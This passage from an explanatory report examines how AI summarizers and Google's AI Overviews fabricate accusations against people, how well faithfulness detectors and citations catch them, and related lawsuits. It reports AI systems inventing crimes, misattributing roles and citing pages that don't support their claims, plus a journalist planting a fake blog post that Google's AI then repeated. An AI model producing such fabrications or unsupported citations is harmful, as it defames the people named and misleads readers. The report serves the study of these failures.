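There is more evidence that the mix of errors can change. In ReTold-2k, Causal Fading was seven times as common in stories as in summaries, while Claim Laundering was less common. That comparison was between tasks rather than models, which Park and colleagues deliberately avoided ranking. The experiment on replacing unsupported names is more relevant, because the system made fewer additions from outside the source but misused more of what was in it. Gemini's poor result in the EBU study also shows that sourcing problems can raise an error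 total without anyone being accused.

The general rate is probably informative when two models differ widely. If Vectara's detector works equally well on both, a model with a rate of 13.6% will make more false accusations than one with a rate of 3.3%, unless accusations appear in the second model's faulty summaries more than four times as often. That is possible but would be surprising. Between models at 10% and 12%, a modest difference in how often faulty summaries contain accusations would be enough to reverse the order, so the general rate is a poor basis for choosing between them if a buyer cares about false accusations.

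Even a good prediction of the order wouldn't give the rate, because *s* must also depend on what people ask a model to summarize. It should be close to zero for a company that summarizes equipment manuals, and much higher for a search engine whose users type people's names followed by "fraud" or "arrest". A model with a given leaderboard score could therefore be safe enough for the company but dangerous for the search engine.

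## Whether faithfulness metrics and entity checks detect accusations

Hallucination rates like Vectara's are calculated by software, so they leave out any false accusation the software misses. Most types of detector date from 2019 to 2024, when they mainly checked the output of weaker models. Tests since 2025 have measured how these older methods and some newer ones perform on more recent summaries.

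The Harbour Fund story illustrates the differences between them. In the source, police arrested Paul Marsh on suspicion of stealing from the fund, and the auditor Dana Cole reported the missing money.

### Checking names

The simplest detectors look for names in the summary that are missing from the source. Nan and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2021. Software picks out the names of people, places and organisations in the summary, searches the source for each one, and calculates

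entity precision = summary entities that occur in the source / all summary entities.

"Police charged Ian Reed with stealing from the Harbour Fund" scores 1/2 because only one of its two names, the fund's, is in the source. "Dana Cole stole from the Harbour Fund" is just as false but scores 2/2 because both names are in the source. An accurate sentence about Marsh's arrest would get the same perfect score.

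The matching rule also lets wrong first names pass. Nan and colleagues count a name as found if any part of it occurs in the source, so "Barack Obama" matches an article that mentions only "Obama". "Peter Marsh stole from the Harbour Fund" also scores 2/2, although the source never mentions a Peter. BART's wrong name for a football captain, Gary Anderson, would also have passed. A stricter rule would catch these wrong first names, but it would also flag every correct first name that the source leaves out.

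High scores on this measure are therefore not very reassuring. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, BART reached 99.4% before any cleaning of its training data. On the BBC articles in XSum, it reached 99.0% after Nan and colleagues cleaned the data and trained the model to list the important names before writing the summary. Almost every name in those summaries came from the source, but the scores don't show whether each person did what the summary claimed. Nan and colleagues left such errors to future work and called them much harder to identify.

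Cao and colleagues tried to separate true additions from false ones. One language model estimates the probability of a name given the rest of the summary, and another estimates it given the source as well. If the source barely changes the probability, the name is more likely to be false. A classifier then takes the two probabilities and whether the name appears in the source, and compares them with labeled examples.

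This method identified true names with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for simple word matching. But an accusation absent from the source is fabricated even if it is true, so spotting additions of any kind is the more relevant task. The method barely improved on word matching at that task, with 93.1% accuracy against 92.9%. Cao and colleagues also excluded the 55 names and other entities where the summary misused something from the source, a group that would include role errors. Neither result shows whether the method would catch an accusation such as "Dana Cole stole from the Harbour Fund".

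A model's own uncertainty might reveal errors that name matching misses. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* using HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote from memory. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, including ordinary words as well as names, and labeled 15% of them as false. The best of five uncertainty scores rated a random false unit as more uncertain than a random true one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its best setting, it caught 66% of the false units, but 62% of the units it flagged were true.

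Personal names had the lowest error rate of any name type, at 13.4%, probably because the prompt told ChatGPT whom to write about. Errors were most common at the ends of sentences, affecting 36% of the last six words compared with 9% of the first six. If summaries follow the same pattern, a sentence about a real suspect may start with the right name and end with the wrong crime, and a name check would mainly cover the part that is right. Biographies written from memory are only loosely comparable to summaries, though, because a summarizer has a source to copy from.

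### Checking whether the source implies the sentence

An entailment model estimates whether one text must be true if another text is true. To check a summary, it treats the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. In the first attempts, in 2019, models trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026).

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) checked each summary sentence against the whole document rather than against one source sentence at a time. It gave two reasons: a summary sentence may combine facts from several places, and a "he" in the source may refer to someone named a paragraph earlier.

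Later detectors differ mainly in what they compare and how they are trained. SummaC (2022) returned to comparing pairs of sentences and combined their entailment scores. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on false examples that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. HHEM is Vectara's detector.

The table shows the label a perfect entailment model would give each of five sentences, along with its entity precision. Only the first sentence is faithful to the source.

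| Summary sentence | Entity precision | Does the source entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police suspect Paul Marsh of stealing from the Harbour Fund. | 2/2 | Yes |
| Police charged Ian Reed with stealing from the Harbour Fund. | 1/2 | No |
| Dana Cole stole from the Harbour Fund. | 2/2 | No |
| Paul Marsh has an earlier conviction for fraud. | 1/1 | No |
| Paul Marsh stole from the Harbour Fund. | 2/2 | No |

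Entailment is in principle the right test, since it rejects all four false sentences. But the result for the fraud conviction depends on which documents the system has retrieved. If a search also returns the court record of another Paul Marsh, that record entails "Paul Marsh has an earlier conviction for fraud". To reject the sentence, the model would also need to detect that the two documents concern different men, which is a separate task from checking entailment.

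Real models must also detect small differences in wording. The claim "Paul Marsh stole from the Harbour Fund" repeats nearly everything in the source except the words "on suspicion of", so a detector that relies too much on shared words could easily pass it.

### Asking questions and splitting claims

QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022) check a summary by generating questions from it, answering each question once from the summary and once from the source, and comparing the answers.

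Question-answering metrics should work well for role errors. From "Dana Cole stole from the Harbour Fund", the software might generate the question "Who stole from the Harbour Fund?" The answer from the summary is Cole, and the source gives either Marsh or no answer, so the two don't match. But the same question could miss attribution loss. If the summary states that Marsh stole the money, both answers may be "Paul Marsh", because he is the only suspect in the source. The software would catch the error only if it gave no name when answering from the source.

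Another approach splits a summary into short claims and checks each separately, as FActScore (2023) and RAGAS (2024) do. In the sentence "Dana Cole, the fund's auditor, reported the missing money and stole it", there are three claims, and only the last is false. A detector that judges the whole sentence might pass it because most of it is right, but a detector that splits the sentence would check the accusation on its own.

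Splitting can also introduce errors. If the software shortens "Police suspect that Marsh stole the money" to "Marsh stole the money", it will reject a faithful summary. Splitting also doesn't help much with namesakes. In the biography that combined two men called Dick Hanley, each date had support in a real article, so a checker that looked at the dates one by one would have found nothing wrong.

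### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now give the source and the summary to a large language model and prompt it to find unsupported claims. The original FACTS Grounding test combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to reduce the effect of any model's bias towards its own answers.

A judge model's prompt can list the errors that matter most. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a judge of financial summaries ten categories, including missing qualifiers and facts attributed to the wrong entity. These are close to attribution loss and role errors. The judge, GPT-4.1, also rates severity. It evaluates each summary twice, and one adverse verdict marks the summary as faulty. That should catch more errors than a single run but also produce more false alarms.

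*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that fluent writing often fools model judges, but that a judge told that a summary is unfaithful can often find errors it would otherwise miss. The researchers therefore have several models debate each summary, half starting from the position that it is faithful and half from the position that it isn't. If the models can't agree, other models decide. In their tests, the debate found more errors than single judges did.

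Starting from suspicion seems sensible for accusations, since a careful editor would do the same. Koupaee and colleagues also argue that some summaries can fairly be read in two ways, so they can't be labelled simply faithful or unfaithful. For example, "Police arrested Paul Marsh over a theft with Dana Cole's help" could mean that Cole helped the police or the thief. They would identify such cases before scoring faithfulness. This is fair to the model being evaluated, but the sentence still needs rewriting because some readers will take it as an accusation against Cole.

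### How accurate detectors are on difficult summaries

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, tested detectors on 750 summaries that ten models wrote of 75 passages. They chose passages whose summaries had divided popular detectors, because obvious errors are easy to catch. Human annotators marked suspect parts of each summary with one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" covers clear errors that contradict the passage or add something it doesn't support.
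- "Benign" covers additions that are missing from the passage but that a reader would accept, such as the first name of a president.
- "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people might differ.

A summary with no such marks is "consistent". The annotators' examples of unwanted errors include changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat", which turns a reported belief into a fact. Some passages also combine facts about two unrelated people, such as the actors Sheryl Lee and Sheryl Lee Ralph, to trick a model into confusing them.

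The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unfaithful summaries flagged + share of faithful summaries passed).

A detector that guesses, or that passes everything, scores 50%. The best detector in the study, RAGAS with GPT-4o, scored 62.3%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were unwanted errors passed as consistent.

RAGAS was worse at finding the faulty sentence than at judging the whole summary. Its balanced accuracy on individual sentences was 50.0%, no better than guessing. The best sentence-level result was 58.4%, from a version of MiniCheck. An editor warned about a summary would still have little help finding the accusation in it.

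Bao and colleagues count benign additions as acceptable when they score detectors. If a summary correctly mentioned a conviction that the passage left out, annotators could label the addition benign, and a detector that passed it would get credit. That detector would be wrong under the definition of a fabricated accusation.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. (In RAG, a model retrieves documents before it answers.) The comparison excludes benign and questionable summaries, so its scores aren't comparable with the 62.3% above. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the detectors. For GPT-4o and o3-mini, it shows results with the FACTS prompt when they judged whole summaries and with the RAGAS prompt when they judged claims.

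| Detector | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, split into claims | Average of four datasets, whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 55.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 55.7% | 60.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 65.3% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 67.4% | 75.0% |

HHEM helped select the FaithBench passages, which probably lowers its score on whole summaries. Splitting summaries into claims helped the smaller detectors on this difficult set but not the two large models. Neither this comparison nor the one by Bao and colleagues includes SummaC, QAGS or QAFactEval, so it is unclear how those older methods would perform on the same summaries.

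Tamber and colleagues' new method, FaithJudge, reached 84.0%. It shows a language model other summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them, before the model judges a summary. The best version uses o3-mini, which scored at most 68.8% without those examples, so the gain of 15 percentage points comes from the examples rather than a stronger model.

FaithJudge still misses many errors. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81.3%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (86.7%). It also needs human annotations for every article, which is feasible for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles but not for a search overview about someone arrested this morning.

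Even these error rates would be a problem for anyone looking for something rare. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains a fabricated accusation and all the others are faithful. Among 100,000 summaries, a detector as accurate as FaithJudge would catch about 81 of the 100 accusations but also flag about 13,300 faithful summaries. A reviewer would have to read more than 160 flagged summaries for each accusation found. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench consists of difficult ones.

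### Results for particular kinds of error

A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences in how well it detects different kinds of error. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark errors in 192 summaries of conversations between people and a chatbot, then gave several models a definition and examples of one error at a time and measured how well each model found it. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

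| Error | Closest kind of accusation | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint Distortion: a speaker's statement becomes a fact | Attribution loss | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Speaker Misattribution: the summary confuses the speakers | Role error | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Wrong Linking: real details go with the wrong items | Role error | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Extrinsic Conversation: a speaker "says" something new | Invention | 62.8% | 64.7% |

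A count of attribution losses would depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5 was fairly good at finding them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better than chance. Both models detected swapped speakers more easily than invented remarks. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

Ramnath and colleagues consider Viewpoint Distortion acceptable when the stakes are low but a problem when they are high. Their source conversations are mostly everyday chats, such as a request for a recipe. A judge might check "Marsh stole the money" more carefully than an unattributed remark about mushrooms, but this test can't show whether it does.

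Judges did much better with errors that researchers had planted. For *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models insert errors into accurate summaries of news and encyclopedia articles. One method assigned two people's actions to only one of them, much like a role error. Another restated a forecast as fact, much like attribution loss.

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o missed the error in only four of 64 texts in the class that includes merged actions, three of 85 in the class that includes forecasts, and none of 38 with added details. It often mislabeled the error, but for someone falsely accused, detecting the error matters more than labeling it correctly.

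Newer models were not always better. When neither model had a worked example, GPT-5 recognised 41% of the texts without planted errors as error-free, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Some of the errors GPT-5 flagged may have been real, because a human check of 20 of these texts found errors in two. Still, a newsroom using a judge this strict would have to review most of its accurate summaries, which could be impractical.

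A detector's performance on planted errors is also a poor predictor of its performance on natural ones. Bai and colleagues trained a detector on errors from the same process, and one version correctly labeled all 64 texts in the class with merged actions. It correctly labeled only 24% of natural errors of the same class in FRANK, a dataset of summaries by earlier models. The scoring understates the detector's performance when a summary contains several errors, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A detector that finds every planted accusation in a test could therefore miss many that models produce themselves.

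### One accusation among ten sentences

A detector can recognise an accusation as unsupported and still pass the summary. Suppose it scores each of ten sentences from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). Nine harmless sentences score 0.95, and "Dana Cole stole from the Harbour Fund" scores 0.05. The average is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86.

With a pass mark of 0.5, the summary's average score passes easily. It would still pass if the accusation scored zero, and adding accurate sentences would raise the average. Using the minimum score, 0.05, correctly fails the summary.

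Human annotators also seem to average across sentences. In most benchmarks, they give each summary one label, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks and compared the results with the human labels. In two benchmarks, the human labels agreed better with the average of the sentence scores than with the minimum for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

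The researchers then examined summaries that annotators had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A human reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The confirmed errors included wrong names and wrong attributions, so not all the errors that annotators miss are trivial.

If people label a mostly accurate summary as faithful despite one false accusation, a detector that flags the accusation scores lower. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a detector can rise in the rankings by averaging accuracy across a summary, as people do, without getting better at finding errors. Models trained on such labels may also learn to overlook isolated errors.

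Scoring a summary by its lowest sentence score increases false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of accurate sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 40% of accurate ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A sensible compromise would be to use the minimum for sentences that accuse someone and the average for the rest. The evaluator would then need a reliable way to find the accusations, but that should be easier than deciding whether the source supports them.

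### What each detector can be expected to catch

The table combines the results above with inferences from each method's design. It assumes that the evaluator looks at individual sentences or claims and doesn't average their scores.

| Detector | Invention | Role error | Identity conflation | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | Only if the accused or another name is new | No | No | No |
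| Entailment model | Usually | Sometimes | Not if the namesake's page is among the sources | Sometimes, but the wording is very close |
| Question answering | Usually | Usually | Not if the namesake's page is among the sources | Doubtful |
| Claim splitting | Usually | Usually | Not if each claim has support in some source | Yes, if the split keeps "police suspect" |
| Language model as judge | Often | Often | Unclear | Depends heavily on the judge |

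Invented accusations are the easiest to detect in principle, because nothing in the source supports them. Identity conflation is the hardest to detect, because every method in the table compares statements with text, and the text may contain a true report of a crime by someone with the same name. A detector would first have to work out which person each document is about, perhaps from ages, addresses or jobs. FaithBench has a few passages that could test this, but its published accuracy figures don't separate them from the rest.

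None of the accuracy figures above measures accusations separately. Vectara excluded articles with objectionable or explicit content from the collection behind FaithBench because models may refuse to summarize them. That probably removed many reports of violent and sexual crimes. Bai and colleagues included encyclopedia articles about law and order, but they report results by type of error, not by subject.

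Park and colleagues come closest, because their judges examined who bore responsibility in news about real crimes and disagreed most when a perpetrator was involved. But the study was designed to measure how models distort news when retelling it, not how accurate the judges are, so it doesn't show how many false accusations against innocent people the judges would have caught.

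## Whether citations protect the person accused

Detectors miss many false accusations, so companies that run AI search also count on readers to open the links beside a summary and check it. This helps Paul Marsh only if readers open a page that shows the accusation is wrong or unsupported, and read it closely enough to notice.

### How a summary gets its links

An AI search usually starts with retrieval. Software turns the user's words into one or more searches, selects some pages, and copies the passages that look most relevant into the model's prompt. The model then writes the summary from those passages and sometimes also from what it learned in training.

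Some systems instruct the model to cite the passage each sentence is based on. Others let the model write first and then search for pages that resemble each sentence. This second method can attach a reputable page to an invented claim. For example, it could cite an article about Marsh's arrest for a false statement that Marsh was convicted, because the two closely resemble each other.

In AI Overviews, parts of the text carry a link symbol, according to LG München I, the Munich court that ruled against Google. Clicking it opens a box of search results, which may be references for that part or further reading. A linked page may therefore discuss Marsh without supporting the sentence beside it.

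### How evaluators score the links

Written as fractions, the two citation measures are:

citation recall = statements that their linked pages fully support / all statements

citation precision = links that support their statement / all links

Suppose a search for Marsh produces these three sentences. The third is false, because the court record belongs to a different Paul Marsh.

| Sentence | Linked pages | Fully supported? | Links that support it |
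|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrested Paul Marsh on suspicion of theft. | News article | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The auditor Dana Cole reported the missing money. | News article, the fund's home page | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Marsh has an earlier conviction for fraud. | Court record of the other Paul Marsh | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. The home page, which doesn't mention Cole, lowers only precision because the news article already supports that sentence. The false conviction lowers both scores.

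But this assumes the evaluator notices there are two men. The court record reports that a Paul Marsh committed fraud, so an evaluator who reads no further would count the third sentence, the most damaging in the summary, as supported. Recall would then be 100% and precision 75%.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) applied both measures to answers from several AI search products, using human judges. Bing Chat's links supported their statements 89.5% of the time, but only 58.7% of its statements had full support. NeevaAI's links were less reliable (72.0%), but more of its statements had full support (67.6%). On average across the products, about a quarter of the links did not support their statements.

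Both numbers are needed because a false accusation with no link wouldn't have lowered Bing Chat's precision. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, since NeevaAI has closed and Bing Chat has become Copilot.

ALCE, a benchmark from the same year, replaced the human judges with an entailment model to score answers automatically. A link lowers the precision score if it doesn't support the statement by itself and removing it leaves the statement just as well supported, as with the fund's home page. Automatic scoring is cheaper than human judging, but it has the same weakness as other uses of entailment models in handling people who share a name.

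### Whether the model used the page it cites

Wallat and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a page supports a sentence and whether the model relied on that page to write it. A model may answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. Citation recall and precision can't detect this because they compare only the finished sentence with the page.

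Researchers can test whether a model took a claim from the page it cites by altering the page, as Longpre and colleagues altered their passages. If the article now reads "acquitted" and the model still writes "convicted", the model probably took the word from somewhere else.

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim has support can ignore whether the model took it from the cited article or from its training data, but the difference can matter to the person accused. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a court convicted Marsh, and corrects the article after he complains. If the summary relied on the article, it should improve once the search engine has indexed the new version. If the claim came from old copies of the story in the model's training data, the false accusation could survive with the corrected article linked beside it.

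### More accurate answers with weaker links

The largest recent test of Google's links is one Oumi ran for The New York Times. Oumi entered 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. The first two rows below come from the newspaper's account, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Multiplying those figures gives the third row.

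| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Users who wanted a correct answer with supporting evidence were therefore worse off after the upgrade. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asks how anyone can know that an answer without that evidence is true.

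The examples show that links don't always help a reader catch an error. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave the wrong year and linked to three pages. One didn't mention the opening, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave two different years. A reader could have opened all three and still been unsure. According to another overview, there was no record that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own list, which included his name. Anyone who opened that link would have seen the error.

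Google objects that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that contains mistakes, and that they don't reflect what people search for. The first objection does little to weaken the comparison, since both rounds used the same test. The second is more serious. According to The Decoder, SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so they are harder than ordinary searches. They also weren't about accusations. An overview might have better or worse support for an arrest that every local newspaper covered than for the opening date of a museum.

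The measurement has weaknesses. Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi, which can be wrong. Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart. And the published figures don't show whether some of the rise from 37% to 56% came from added detail rather than worse sources. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers, they would have contained more details that the linked pages might not support.

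### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene's lawsuit concerns an overview whose link, he says, led to a page that did not contain the accusation. Keene is an author and television producer who once pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs. In exchange for a pardon, he worked as an FBI informant in prison and helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged, and Apple TV adapted his memoir into the series *Black Bird*.

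Keene alleges that at least four overviews in May and June 2025 contained false statements about him. Three described him as serving a life sentence without parole, and one of those added that he had murdered three women. The fourth described him as convicted of drug trafficking. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that, according to the complaint, did not contain the false statements. These details are from the September 2026 ruling that Volokh excerpts in Reason.

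Three of the four searches were about Keene's net worth, and the fourth was about whether he was still alive. None contained the word "murder" or "prison", so a leading query can't explain the accusation, and a rule against showing overviews for sensitive searches would probably not have stopped it.

Confusion with Hall could explain part of the error. Hall is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, where the fourth overview placed Keene. Any full account of Keene's life has to mention Hall, and a model that took "he" to mean Keene instead of Hall would make this mistake. That would be a role error, because the model would have attributed Hall's prison sentence to Keene.

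Confusion between the two men wouldn't fully explain the claim about three murders. Hall's life sentence is for kidnapping, and no court has convicted him of murder. If the model did confuse them, it must also have turned suspicions about Hall into convictions, or made up the number. Nobody outside Google can tell which, because the system's records of those searches aren't public.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. The legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported that Google argued in a January 2026 brief that an overview's disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking it as fact. Google also argued that users could easily check the statements against the linked article or the other search results.

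Judge Thomas Durkin let the case continue on September 14, 2026, for the three overviews about a life sentence. He set the disclaimer aside because Keene disputed that there had been one. Keene's lawyers had found none in test searches, and at this stage the judge had to accept Keene's version of the facts.

Durkin said the cases Google cited did not establish that a link to a correct source cures a false statement. A reader would discover the contradiction only by reading the Wikipedia article, and many ordinary users wouldn't do that because they would have no reason to doubt the overview. He added that citations make an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, so that further research seems unnecessary, which would mean the link did Keene some harm.

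Google had also relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought the situations were wholly different. The journalist in that case had chosen to use a chatbot, knew that it had made things up before, and had seen several warnings. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts and has had no such warnings. The distinction seems right, although it would be weaker if Google could prove that a clear disclaimer appeared under each overview.

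Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the filing alleges that false statements continued to appear until late September, including the one about Butner, which he dates to June 2026. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received apologies. Those complaints to Google matter because the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Google had not answered the amended complaint when the article appeared, and the case has not gone to trial.

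One of the newer statements shows how a link can mislead even a reader who opens it. It allegedly described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene did receive a ten-year sentence in a marijuana case, but he says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. A reader who found the ten-year sentence and the marijuana in a linked article might well stop there without checking the weapons claim.

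### The Munich judgment

The judgment of May 28, 2026 is the most detailed court decision on whether links excuse a false overview. The overviews were about two publishing companies, so they don't count as fabricated accusations against a person, but the court's reasoning about links doesn't depend on that.

Someone had searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and connected the publishers with subscription traps run by other companies. LG München I treated the connection as untrue because the publishers had sworn that it did not exist and Google offered nothing substantial to contradict them.

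None of the linked pages made the connection. The first was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. An evaluator would have given that link no credit for precision, but a hurried reader would have seen a law firm's name next to the word "scam".

Google argued that sensible users understand from the links that the content comes from other websites. It added at the hearing that users can check an overview and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users may be able to check, but held that this doesn't normally free anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already apply the same rule to newspapers, where a false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The court also pointed out that, given the purpose Google itself describes, overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to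 read all the linked pages anyway.

The judges then asked why Google couldn't compare the overview with its sources. German law lets the operator of an ordinary search engine wait to act until someone reports an obvious violation, because the operator can't investigate every page on the web. An overview is easier to check because Google has both the text and the pages behind it, and can compare them without contacting anyone. According to the court, Google failed to do this even after the publishers complained.

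Google's handling of those complaints is not encouraging for people without lawyers. The publishers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced much the same overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

The court also saw that requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would leave a gap. The publishers couldn't take action against the linked websites, because those websites had never made the false claims. If Google could also refuse to act whenever confirming the error took some investigation, nobody would be answerable for the accusation. Marsh would face the same gap if an overview turned an accurate report of his arrest into a claim that he had been convicted.

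The injunction is interim, and Google defeated two of the publishers' requests, including one about a statement that didn't appear in the overviews. A Google spokesperson said the company invests heavily in the quality of overviews so that the vast majority are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in mid-June.

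Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions by other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that reach similar results under different laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore decide the question even if the Munich case goes no further.

### How many readers open the links

Google and the two courts disagree about what readers do, and a Pew Research Center study offers some evidence. It followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. So people who saw a summary also opened fewer of the other pages that might have corrected it.

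Most searches are trivial, so people may be more careful than usual when a summary accuses someone they are about to hire. Nobody seems to have measured whether they are. If 1% of readers open a link, 990 of every 1,000 people who read a false accusation leave without checking it. Even if the accusation made them 20 times as likely to click, 800 would leave without checking, and some of the other 200 would open a page that didn't help.

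The Decoder suggests that about 90% accuracy is enough for most users to skip the source pages. If so, greater accuracy could make the remaining errors more dangerous to the people they concern, because readers who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one. Google could test this with its own data. It has disputed studies that found a loss of traffic to other websites, but it has not published its own figures.

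The lawsuits offer a few examples of people who apparently didn't check. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that an overview falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. According to its complaint, as quoted in Reason, none of the many sources Google cited contained that information. One customer allegedly ended a $39,680 contract after searching for the company, and another allegedly turned down a $26,400 proposal the next day. If the complaint is accurate, the customers could have found that the sources didn't support the claim, but they would have had to read all of them, because one page that doesn't mention a lawsuit proves little.

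### What links can still do

A link works best when the page plainly contradicts the summary, like the list with Yo-Yo Ma's name. It also helps when the source doesn't exist. According to Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed*, Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented news articles about him and gave web addresses for them, and that people could tell the articles were fake only by clicking on the addresses.

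Links protect the accused person less when the linked page doesn't contain the accusation, and they can do harm when the page seems to confirm it. Someone who opens the court record of the other Paul Marsh will see the right name and a real conviction, and may become more certain that the accusation is true. To notice the mistake, the reader would need to know the accused Marsh's age or address and think to compare it with the record.

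A perfect citation score also wouldn't protect anyone from a bad source. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post that placed him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI listed him first among journalists in competitive eating and cited the championship, according to the Miami Herald. Google replied that its spam protections block most such material and that most of these examples are unrealistic searches. Using the same trick to accuse someone of a made-up crime would produce a summary that accurately cites its source and still ruins the person accused.

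The argument that links let readers check a summary therefore holds for only a few readers and some pages, so it is a poor reason to treat a summary with links as safe. The finding that NotebookLM hallucinated less than two other tools doesn't change this, because it concerns what the tool wrote, not how readers used the citations.

Links help the accused more once the accusation has been discovered. Keene, Wolf River and the Munich publishers could all compare the overview with the pages it cited, and that comparison is central to their complaints. Without a list of sources, they would have had to prove that no page anywhere supported the claim. A newspaper or employer that hears a denial can make the same comparison in a few minutes.

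Citations could protect the accused still more if the company checked the summary against its sources before anyone saw it, as the Munich court thought possible. The court didn't consider how well software would do this, and the detectors tested so far would miss some fabricated accusations and block some accurate reports. But false alarms do less harm in a search engine than in most other uses of a detector. If the software wrongly blocks a true sentence about Marsh's arrest, the page still links to the newspaper article that reported it. Searching would be less convenient, and real wrongdoing might get less attention, which is a serious loss when the accused is powerful.

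Namesakes would still be hard to tell apart with such a check, but not impossible. After the publishers in Munich complained, searches for their shop and the word "scam" began to produce overviews that warned users not to confuse the shop with the dubious business that had appeared in a similar context.

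## Whether weighting errors by harm changes the results

If some false accusations will always get past detectors and readers, a buyer needs to know which system makes the fewest. A harm-weighted score helps only if it ranks systems differently from a plain error count. In the earlier comparison of two models, the ranking changed at a weight of 6, but those models made a false accusation in one of every 200 summaries. If accusations were rarer, it would take a larger weight to change the ranking.

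### The formula

A harm-weighted score multiplies the rate of each type of error by its harm weight and adds the results:

score = *r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + … + *rₖwₖ*

Here *r* is the number of errors of one type per 100 summaries, and *w* is the weight of that type. A lower score is better. If every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary error rate.

Suppose System A makes 2 ordinary errors per 100 summaries and no fabricated accusations. System B makes 1 error per 100 summaries, and 5% of its errors are fabricated accusations. If an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and an accusation has a weight of *w*, the scores are

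A = 2 and B = 0.95 + 0.05*w*.

B looks better until *w* exceeds 21. At a weight of 10, B scores 1.45 and is still better. At a weight of 50, it scores 3.45 and is clearly worse.

More generally, let *r* be a system's errors of all types per 100 summaries, and *a* the accusations among them. The two systems tie when

*w* = 1 + (*r*_A − *r*_B) / (*a*_B − *a*_A).

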